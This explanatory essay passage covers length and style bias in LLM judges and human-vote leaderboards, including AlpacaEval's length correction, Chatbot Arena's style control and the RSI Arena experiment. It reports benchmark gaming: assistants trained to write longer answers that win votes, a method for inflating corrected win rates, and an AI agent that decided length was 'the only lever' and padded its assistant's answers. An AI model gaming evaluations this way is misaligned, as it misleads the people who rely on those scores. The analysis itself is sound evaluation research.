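Both comparisons with people can make an unbiased judge look biased, because human labels contain mistakes. If the longer answer is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and people choose wrongly in 20% of cases regardless of length, they pick the longer answer 620 times and the shorter one 380 times. A judge that is always right disagrees with 60 of the 620 choices (10%) and 140 of the 380 (37%). The formula therefore gives it a length bias of 0.27, and it picks the longer answer eight percentage points more often than people do.

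Part of GPT-4's 0.328 may therefore come from noise in the human labels. The padded lists avoid this problem because only the length changes, so nobody has to label the pairs. But real answers seldom differ in such an artificial way.

### Why judges favour length

Longer answers often contain more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared complete answers with versions that had been cut short, and all five judges correctly preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. According to Borisov and colleagues' summary, Hu and colleagues argue that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. The instructions to the judge can also encourage this preference. A widely used prompt from MT-Bench includes depth and level of detail among its criteria, along with accuracy.

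Detail is useful only if it is correct, and judges are often poor at checking that. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. One question asks for the name of a park. The correct answer is that the image does not show the name, while the other answer confidently gives one.

GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of those where they preferred the less informative one. Hiding the image lowered its overall accuracy by just one point, so it was hardly using the image to judge. Yet the judges often answered such questions correctly when Zou and colleagues asked them directly, so they were able to notice the error but didn't use that ability when judging.

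Detail seems to matter more than length itself. Zou and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of nearly equal length, and the gap between the two accuracies fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. GPT-4o had labelled which answers were more informative, so these figures depend partly on how it rates informativeness.

Giving the judge a reference answer reduces the bias. In one version of the test, the judge first corrected both answers against the image and merged them into a reference, then compared the original answers with it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, and its length bias, measured essentially as Saito did, fell from 32.9 to 20.3 points. Zheng and colleagues had seen a similar effect in mathematics. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, including answers to problems it could solve, but in only 3 of 20 when it solved the problem first and its solution was included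 in the prompt.

Judges may also have learned the preference from people. In the conversations that Saito and colleagues used, people tended to choose the longer response too, and the data used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have reflected the same preference. They offer this only as a possible explanation, since OpenAI's training data is not public.

### How the preference makes assistants wordier

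The same human choices also shape the assistants that judges compare. In a common form of post-training, developers collect pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The reward model also uses the Bradley-Terry model, but it scores single answers instead of whole chatbots. If the longer of two otherwise similar answers wins 60% of the time, the best fit scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap is the same whether people wanted the extra words or merely associated them with effort.

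Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to earn a higher average reward. Making answers longer is easier than making them better, so the assistant's answers can grow even when the extra text is useless. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits this growth but doesn't remove the incentive to write longer answers.

Shen and colleagues (2023), as cited by Borisov and colleagues, found that reward models gave systematically higher scores to longer responses, even when the extra text did not make them more helpful. Singhal and colleagues (2024), cited in a study of news summaries, found that length alone can strongly affect how good an output seems. Direct preference optimization, which trains an assistant on choices between answers without a separate reward model, can also lengthen its answers.

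Judge models can replace people in choosing the better answers for training data, and their lower price makes this tempting. Saito and colleagues paid about $0.05 for each GPT-4 verdict and put the price of a human one at around $0.75. An assistant trained on a judge's choices will tend to write what that judge prefers, and will then score well in any ranking that uses the same judge or a similar one.

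A change of style can greatly affect such scores. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 selected conversations with ChatGPT. Its average mark from GPT-4 on MT-Bench rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. They attribute the higher marks to a style that GPT-4 rates more highly. Some of the gain was surely useful, because the original model had not been trained to answer questions and often repeated itself.

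Borisov and colleagues measured how wordy assistants have become. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, such as a request for the capital of Australia, and counted the characters each model produced beyond a minimal answer. The typical excess varied about tenfold across 76 models. Training on preferences is now routine for assistants, so a spread this large suggests that developers can do a lot to keep answers short.

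Borisov and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiang and Lee (2024) in which assistants received mathematics problems whose answers were already in the text. Many still wrote out long calculations, some of them wrong. GPT-4, acting as the judge, systematically preferred long answers, even when the long one was wrong and the short one was right.

### Judges in 2026

Recent studies still find a preference for length, though its size depends heavily on the judge and the material. In the study of news summaries, the researchers tried to remove its effect by making all summaries about equally long. When asked for a given length, the four models hit the target range in only 7% to 60% of their first drafts, so the researchers had a program count the words and send each summary back until it was close to 10% of the article's length.

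The longer summary then won about 57% of decided pairs instead of 74%, and the average difference in length between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. So the longer summaries lost roughly 70% of their advantage over an even split. Some of that lost advantage may not have been bias, because cutting a dozen words from a summary can also remove a fact. The study has no human verdicts to show how much of it was bias.

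Once length was controlled for, the order of the summaries became the main problem. When the judges had to name a winner, they contradicted themselves in 24% to 53% of pairs by picking the same position in both orders. The rate depended on the judge and the layout of the prompt. When judges can't tell two texts apart by quality, they apparently choose based on some other difference. The researchers got more consistent verdicts by allowing ties and having the judge assess each criterion before deciding.

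*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judge models with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Averaged over five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, the judges favoured the longer answer 64.9% of the time, while people did so 60.2% of the time. When the annotator saw a tie but the judge named a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with rates ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

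These figures probably overstate the bias somewhat. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so a "tie" may hide a small real difference. People called far more ties than judges did, and a tie seems to count as half a vote for each answer, which pulls the human figure toward 50%. On overall quality, where people rarely called ties, the excess was 3.2 points, compared with the average of 4.7. It was close to zero when the two answers were of similar length, but reached 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

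The next table shows the results for eight of the judges. The last column gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, compared with people | Same verdict after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +11.3 points | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +9.9 | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | 83.2% |
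| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | +2.2 | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | 31.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 | 41.9% |

The last two judges favoured length less than people did, but not because they were better judges. In 45.7% of pairs, Qwen2.5 7B chose whichever answer came first, even when the order was swapped. A judge that always did this would pick the longer answer half the time. GPT-5 is otherwise fairly consistent, but in English it chose the longer answer 4.4 percentage points less often than people did. In Hindi, people preferred the longer answer 77% of the time, and the average judge did so less often.

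Claude Sonnet 4's measured preference for length depended on the test. It favoured longer answers more than people did in *PRIMEAPE*, but in *Judging the Judges* it was the only one of five judges that preferred concise answers. In some of that study's pairs, one answer had added filler. Claude and GPT-4o marked down the filler but still rewarded answers that were more complete. A judge may recognize obvious padding and still give too much credit to the extra material in an ordinary long answer.

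*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) covers questions that need a detailed explanation. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice on 419 pairs and picked the longer answer in 248 of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar imbalance, picking the longer answer in 248 disagreements and the shorter in 184. Llama 4's split was 232 to 199, which could easily be chance. Mistakes in the human labels could again produce part of the imbalance, and many of these labels come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange rather than from careful graders.

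The strongest evidence in favour of judges comes from questions about computer code. In *DEEPREPOQA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2026) had three experts and three newer judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) mark 360 answers. The correlation between the experts' average mark and the judges' was 0.98 for answers under 100 words, 0.99 for those of 100 to 300 words, and 0.92 for longer ones. The judges were slightly stricter than the experts at every length. The gap between their marks narrowed somewhat as answers got longer, but length accounted for only about 3% of the variation in that gap.

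The judges had three advantages in this test that they lack in close comparisons between good chatbots. They marked each answer separately for correctness, completeness and other qualities instead of choosing between two answers. Most of the questions have answers that a judge can check against a reference. The systems also differed widely in quality, by about 25 points out of 100 in a typical pair, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

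A clear length bias does not always change a ranking. In *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that assess spoken answers, every judge favoured the longer of two answers that people had rated as equal. The order of the systems still stayed the same, because people had rated only about 20% of the pairs as equal and no system benefited much more than the others. Written answers can vary more in length between models. In the Norwegian part of *PRIMEAPE*, one GPT model's answers averaged 395 words and a Claude model's only 137, so any preference for length would have favoured the GPT model in most of their comparisons.

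## Adjusting rankings for answer length, from 2024

Since 2024, evaluators have usually adjusted for answer length statistically rather than asking chatbots for answers of the same length. Models follow length requests poorly, as the study of news summaries found, and most readers want to know how a chatbot answers by default. The evaluator estimates from past verdicts how much a difference in length changes the odds of winning, then calculates what the ratings would be without that effect. Two versions became standard, one for the judge model in AlpacaEval and one for the human votes in Chatbot Arena.

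### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval gives every chatbot the same 805 instructions. For each one, a judge model outputs the probability that the chatbot's answer is better than that of a fixed baseline model, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. In early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. AlpacaEval randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for the judge's preference for longer ones, because people showed a similar preference in the data its creators had examined. Once AlpacaEval became a public ranking, developers could exploit the judge's preference much further by making their chatbots' answers longer.

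Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the chatbot's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum into a probability with the function σ from the reward-model formula. For a chatbot m, the baseline b and an instruction x, it is

P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

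- θ_m − θ_b is the model term, the general difference in strength between the two models.
- φ_m · tanh(d / s) is the length term. Here d is the length of the chatbot's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ_m is the strength of the length effect for that chatbot.
- (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x is the instruction term. It allows for the baseline being better at some tasks than at others, with γ_x as the difficulty of instruction x.

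The tanh function limits the effect of length. It turns a length difference of one standard deviation into 0.76 and a difference of three into 0.995, so making an already long answer longer has little further effect.

To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. Suppose the model term is −0.5, φ_m is 1 and the instruction term is zero. If the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, its predicted chance of winning is σ(−0.5 − 0.76), or 22%. At equal length it is σ(−0.5), or 38%, which is the figure used in the average. If a chatbot's answers are nearly always shorter than the baseline's, few of the comparisons are close to equal length, so its corrected win rate is partly an extrapolation.

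To test the correction, the team told six models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible, and compared the results with their normal answers. The table shows win rates in percent for three of the models.

| Win rate and type of answer | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 2.1 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, concise | 22.9 | 9.2 | 13.7 |
| Raw, normal | 50.0 | 15.7 | 18.3 |
| Raw, detailed | 64.3 | 24.4 | 24.6 |
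| Corrected, concise | 41.9 | 18.2 | 23.0 |
| Corrected, normal | 50.0 | 25.3 | 23.7 |
| Corrected, detailed | 51.6 | 30.3 | 23.2 |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, and the length correction reduced that change to about 10 points. The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral but much less well for Claude 2.1, whose corrected score still varied by 12 points. Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate, because shorter answers can leave out something useful.

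The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). *Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later reported a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 for AlpacaEval 2.0 on sets of 15 to 66 models, but doesn't specify whether this used the corrected win rate.

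Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust its ranking for length in early 2024, so any preference for long answers among its voters was part of the standard AlpacaEval was meant to match. A better match after the correction suggests that the judge rewarded length more than people did. It doesn't show that people are indifferent to length, or that removing the whole effect of length is right.

Commercial models with short answers gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers little more than half as long as the baseline's. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it moved up 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Three open models trained on preference data, all with answers longer than the baseline's, fell eight places each. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias, since their developers may have used AlpacaEval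 as a target.

Correcting for length can also create a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a chatbot's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer is much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers then always lose and the full-length ones mostly win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When the team did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ_m, so that the regression attributes as much as possible to the model term. This cut the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one. The same trick added 40.8 points to an alternative score, which averages the win rate on longer answers with the win rate on shorter ones.

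Tricks for raising benchmark scores don't have to involve length. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every instruction achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that had started Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes. Users had been asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and the Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four traits to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of an answer in tokens and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. With ξ for the ratings, as before, the formula is

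P(A beats B) = σ(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one trait, and each γ is the effect of that trait on the log-odds of a win. The fitting procedure finds the ratings and the four γ values that together make the recorded votes most probable. If every γ is zero, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The regression can separate a model's strength from the length of its answers because length varies from one prompt to the next. If model A beats model B more often on prompts where A's answer is relatively long, the regression attributes part of A's success to length, and only the rest counts toward A's rating.

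LMSYS measures the differences in proportion to the size of the answers:

difference = (trait in A − trait in B) / (trait in A + trait in B).

The formula gives 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, where the same 20-token difference makes one answer twice as long as the other. LMSYS then rescales the results so that z = 1 means one standard deviation across all comparisons, which makes the four coefficients comparable.

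The coefficient for length was 0.249. If two models, A and B, have equal ratings and format their answers alike, but A's answer is one standard deviation longer, the odds that A wins are e^0.249, or about 1.28 to 1, a win rate of 56%. Chatbot Arena multiplies its ratings by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, the extra length has the same effect as a rating lead of about 43 points. The announcement doesn't give the standard deviation. If it were 0.25, for example, the longer answer would have 1.25/0.75, or about 1.7, times as many tokens.

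The coefficients for formatting were much smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one standard deviation ahead in length and all three kinds of formatting would win 58% of the time. That is a 56-point advantage, only 13 points more than for length alone.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the number of lists stood in for length. When two traits usually occur together, the data can show their combined effect much more reliably than the contribution of each, so the lower coefficient does not show that voters hardly notice lists.

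### Which models rose and fell

The next table shows models' overall Chatbot Arena ranks before and after the adjustment. Models can share a rank if their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
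| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models had tied for 6th place, and the adjustment spread them from 4th to 18th. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both small models, fell furthest, while two Claude models rose. The pattern was similar on difficult prompts, where Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a tie for 1st, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

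Adjusting for formatting as well as length lifted Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 10th, even though the formatting coefficients are tiny. The shift in a model's rating depends on both the coefficient and how much the model differs from its opponents in the trait being adjusted for. Where ratings are close together, a few points can move a model several ranks.

Other rankings adopted the method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes one in which users of a chat application occasionally choose between their current model's answer and another model's. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These raw figures also reflect differences in quality between the models. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from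 fifth to tenth.

Style control began as an option in Chatbot Arena. It has been the default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). By then the project had grown into a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. The company has published its ranking code, including the part for style control, so others can rerun the adjustment on the votes it releases.

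### Association and cause

A positive coefficient for length means that, between the same two models, answers win more often when they are longer. It doesn't show that length caused the wins. People may prefer long answers whatever they contain, or they may prefer answers that cover more of the question, which tend to be longer. The regression doesn't measure what each answer contains, so it attributes the extra wins to length in both cases.

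Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of votes, a lead of 100 points, and A's answers are longer by one standard deviation on average. With a coefficient of 0.249, the adjustment cuts the lead by 43 points to 57, which corresponds to a 58% win rate. If voters simply like long answers, 57 points is the better estimate of the difference in content. If A's answers are longer only because they are more complete, 100 points was right and the adjustment has penalised A for being thorough. The votes would be identical in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which is true.

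LMSYS acknowledges this problem in its announcement. When a question requires reasoning, for example, an answer that explains each step is longer and may also be better. The coefficient could instead understate how much voters like length itself. This would happen if models produce rambling answers to questions they can't answer correctly, because their longest answers would then often be poor.

Scale AI's ranking also adjusts for loading time, which probably removes some credit for better answers. Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a delay with careful thought, but the slow models were often reasoning models, which did beat their faster versions on difficult prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 from second to fourth without extended reasoning and from second to seventh with it.

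Whoever designs the ranking must therefore decide which traits count as mere style. *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of models by clinicians, treats the presence of citations as style, along with length and formatting. Yet a doctor who wants to check a claim about a drug has a good reason to prefer an answer with sources. An adjusted rating estimates which model people would prefer if the answers were alike in the chosen traits. A user who will receive the answers as the models write them may care more about the unadjusted rating.

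An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying an answer's length or formatting, keeping its content the same, and randomly assigning the versions to voters. LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials in 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found no evidence that adjustment brought a French ranking closer to independent measures of ability, and they still called for such an experiment.

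### Traits left out of the formula

The adjustment corrects only for traits that someone has measured. If an unmeasured trait correlates with length, its effect becomes part of the length coefficient. Otherwise, its effect stays in the ratings, and a model can still gain from it.

By 2025, many new models had become noticeably more cheerful. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers to Chatbot Arena's regression. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

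Unlike those percentages, the regression takes into account which models wrote the cheerful answers. Its coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, and the one for emoji was practically zero. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, close to its value the year before. Even so, the extended adjustment moved Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down the ranking and Claude 3.7 up.

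Voters sometimes prefer a harsh tone. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%. Chen and colleagues think this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user asks for a harsh answer. In such cases, the tone is part of what makes the answer good. They warn that a positive tone may also correlate with quality in ways the regression can't detect.

The effect of length can also depend on the task. AlpacaEval's correction fits a separate length coefficient for each chatbot, while Chatbot Arena uses one for all models. A shared coefficient is harder for a single developer to manipulate, but it assumes that voters reward length equally in every model and on every kind of prompt. In August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena found that style influenced votes differently when models searched the web. It returned the search ranking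 to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while it studied why.

The same regression can correct for things other than style. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each effect. Correcting for position is easier to justify than correcting for length, because position has no bearing on an answer's quality, while the extra material in a longer answer may well improve it.

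## Votes for longer answers, 2025 to 2026: presentation or quality

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it promoted the high Chatbot Arena rank of one of them, Maverick. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the version on the site, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experimental version wrote expressive answers full of emoji, unlike the one Meta released to the public.

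Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but many users assumed it was the public model. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's match-ups so people could judge for themselves. It wrote, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also tightened its rules and added the public version to the site. AINews' *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports that this version ranked well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

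Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast (quoted by Willison) that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to reach the top of the ranking, and that the released model had no such tuning. The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell from second to fifth place with style control switched on. Length and formatting therefore explain some of its success with voters. The rest could come from its tone, other traits the adjustment didn't cover, or better answers.

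### Publishing the best of many tests

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had tested 27 variants anonymously in Chatbot Arena before the Llama 4 release. Google had tested ten in the first three months of the year. Developers could publish the score of the variant they preferred and keep the others private.

Selecting the highest-rated of several variants inflates the reported rating even if all the variants are equally good. A measured rating is the true rating plus an error that depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. The errors average zero across all variants, but the highest-rated variant is likely to have a positive error. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the higher-rated of two equally good variants has a rating that is too high by 0.56σ on average. The average excess rises to about 1.5σ with ten variants and 2σ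 with 27.

To test this on the real site, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The confidence intervals were about ±21 points, so σ was about 11, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

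Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. LMArena disputed several of their claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point difference was noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the best result benefits from this noise.

LMArena's objection to the paper's simulation is stronger. The simulated gain depended on how much the variants' ratings differed, which the researchers chose themselves. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough check supports this, since 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents give a rating with a standard deviation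 of about 6 points, and the best of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high.

The excess from luck also shrinks as the chosen model collects new votes. If a rating combines 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, an 11-point excess falls to 11 × 3,000/5,000, or about 7 points. LMArena promised that if more than ten variants had been tested in parallel, it would mark ratings as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" tag for models that developers had tested anonymously before release.

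Private testing also lets developers find out what voters like, and new votes don't remove that effect. If voters like long answers with many headings, the winning variant will tend to write them. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena argued that if testing helps models meet the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Whether this is positive depends on why people prefer those answers.

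### What AI agents did with the votes

RSI Arena used style control, Chatbot Arena's default view since May 2025, in an October 2026 experiment on how developers respond to votes. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents act as the developers, each training an assistant from the same 30-billion-parameter Nvidia base model. Visitors then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. In a second round, each agent received the records of its own assistant's comparisons and had three more days to improve the assistant.

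In the first round, voters picked a winner in 999 comparisons where one answer was longer, and they chose the longer one 72% of the time. The longer answer won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The researchers discarded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, and voters passed 100 of 102 checks in which one answer was off-topic.

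Nvidia's own assistant, built from the same base model, took part in both rounds unchanged, so it serves as the reference. The table shows results for six of the agents. The gap is each assistant's rating minus the reference's, adjusted for length and formatting. Benchmark progress is how far each assistant had moved from the base model's score (0%) to the reference's (100%), measured as the median across 12 benchmarks.

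| Agent | Median answer, in tokens | Gap to the reference | Change in benchmark progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | +4 points |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | +1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | −18 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | +3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | +11 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | 0 |

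The assistant trained by DeepSeek improved most, and its answers became about eight times as long. Before any adjustment for style, its gap shrank from 386 points to 81, a gain of 305. Adjusting for length and formatting removes 133 of those points, leaving a gain of 172. A median answer of 61 tokens is only a few sentences, so many of the early answers were probably too short to be useful, and the longer ones may have been much better.

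Length was not the only way to gain. The assistant trained by Step gained 98 points with the same median length. However, 24% of its first-round answers had fewer than 150 characters, and replacing some of those with fuller ones could have won votes without moving the median much. The assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra kept its place with much shorter answers. Across all ten assistants, the rank correlation between the change in length and the change in the gap is about 0.6, just below the 0.65 that Huang and colleagues give as the threshold for ruling out chance with ten models.

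All the gains depend on the reference's first-round rating, which had a 95% interval from 990 to 1,200. If that rating was too high, every assistant's gain is overstated. The median gain was 28 points, so this error could account for all of it. The error doesn't affect the differences between the assistants' gains.

Changes in benchmark progress were unrelated to changes in the gap, with a rank correlation of −0.19. But most of the benchmark changes were only a few points, so a relationship would be hard to detect. The biggest, MiniMax's loss of 18 points, came mostly from answers that no longer ended in the format the scoring programs read. In the first round, where the assistants differed more, benchmark progress and adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.72. Voters therefore tended to prefer the more capable assistants, even though an assistant could later gain votes without becoming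 more capable.

The agents' records show improvements in both quality and presentation. Some agents noticed incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition, and changed their training to fix them. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and rewrote its instructions and training answers so the assistant would write more. Another chose between versions of its assistant using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length alone. The experiment can't show how much the votes helped, because every agent also had three more days of training and there was no comparison group without the votes.

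### Length and formatting in 137,293 French votes

Compar:IA, the French government's public arena, provides a much larger sample. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations with 116 models. They added readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary to the style-control regression, which already covered length and formatting. If a voter stopped partway through a conversation, the researchers measured only the text the voter had seen.

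An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% better odds of winning, which raises an even chance to 52%. Bold text raised the odds by 11.0% and varied vocabulary by 16.8%. Length mattered much more among short answers. One extra standard deviation raised the odds by 44.6% below the median length, enough to win 59% of votes between otherwise equal answers, but by only 6.3% above the median.

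The 8.3% isn't comparable to the 28% that Chatbot Arena's length coefficient implies. Chatbot Arena measures differences in length relative to the length of the answers, while Zilinskas and colleagues measure them in tokens. Even if voters respond to proportional differences in the same way throughout, the effect measured in tokens will look weak overall and strong among short answers.

As in Chatbot Arena, the estimates also depend on which other traits are in the regression. The figure for bold was 20.4% before the researchers added length and language, and 11.0% afterwards. RSI Arena's coefficients were similarly unstable. The length coefficient rose from 0.17 in the first round to 0.39 in the second, while the bold coefficient fell from 0.22 to about zero. The evidence that voters favour long, formatted answers is much stronger than the evidence for which of these traits they respond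 to.

Adjusting for all the measured traits moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48. Compar:IA's public website adjusts for length and formatting by default. In July 2026, that adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

The researchers compared the adjusted ranking with seven capability benchmarks to find out whether it was a better guide to ability. The table gives the rank correlations for the two comparisons that included the most models. The first is with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

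| Comparison | Models | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and adjusting for everything lowered it on six. Each drop could be due to chance, and the drops aren't independent evidence because many of the same models appear in several comparisons. Still, if style were unrelated to ability, removing its effect should have tended to raise the correlations, and there is no sign that it did.

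Individual models can be misleading evidence of whether the adjustment works. GPT-5.3 jumped to first place after it, but the Epoch index had no matching score for that model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155 on the index and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140, yet the public website ranked Flash ahead of Pro both before the adjustment (Flash 5th, Pro 15th) and after it (Flash 12th, Pro 27th).

### The case that voters reward looks

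Visitors are unpaid, and few can check a long answer on a subject they don't know well. An answer with more detail and clear headings looks expert, so it can win even if it is wrong. The data company Surge AI, which makes this argument, reviewed 500 votes from LMArena's ranking and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer to a question about cake pans stated that a round 9-inch pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the round pan has little more than half the area.

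The 52% is hard to interpret. Surge AI sells human evaluation of AI models, so it has an interest in the result, and it doesn't explain how it chose the votes or judged the answers. Careful people also disagree about close pairs. In the MT-Bench experiment described earlier, human graders agreed with each other on 81% of pairs, excluding ties. Surge AI attributes the errors to people who vote after two seconds, but in RSI Arena longer answers won easily among voters who took enough time to read.

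*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) provides better evidence because it takes accuracy into account. The study analysed 128,317 Chatbot Arena votes on English prompts. A language model rated the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated how much accuracy, length, formatting, tone and the identity of the model that wrote the answer each contributed to the vote.

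When two answers came from the same model and had the same accuracy and style, the one that was a standard deviation longer won 60% of the time. An answer with a perfect accuracy score of 10 won only 57% of the time against an otherwise identical answer with a score of 7, so voters gave more weight to the extra length than to those three points of accuracy. An estimated 16% of voters gave accuracy no weight, although mistakes by the judge model could have inflated that share.

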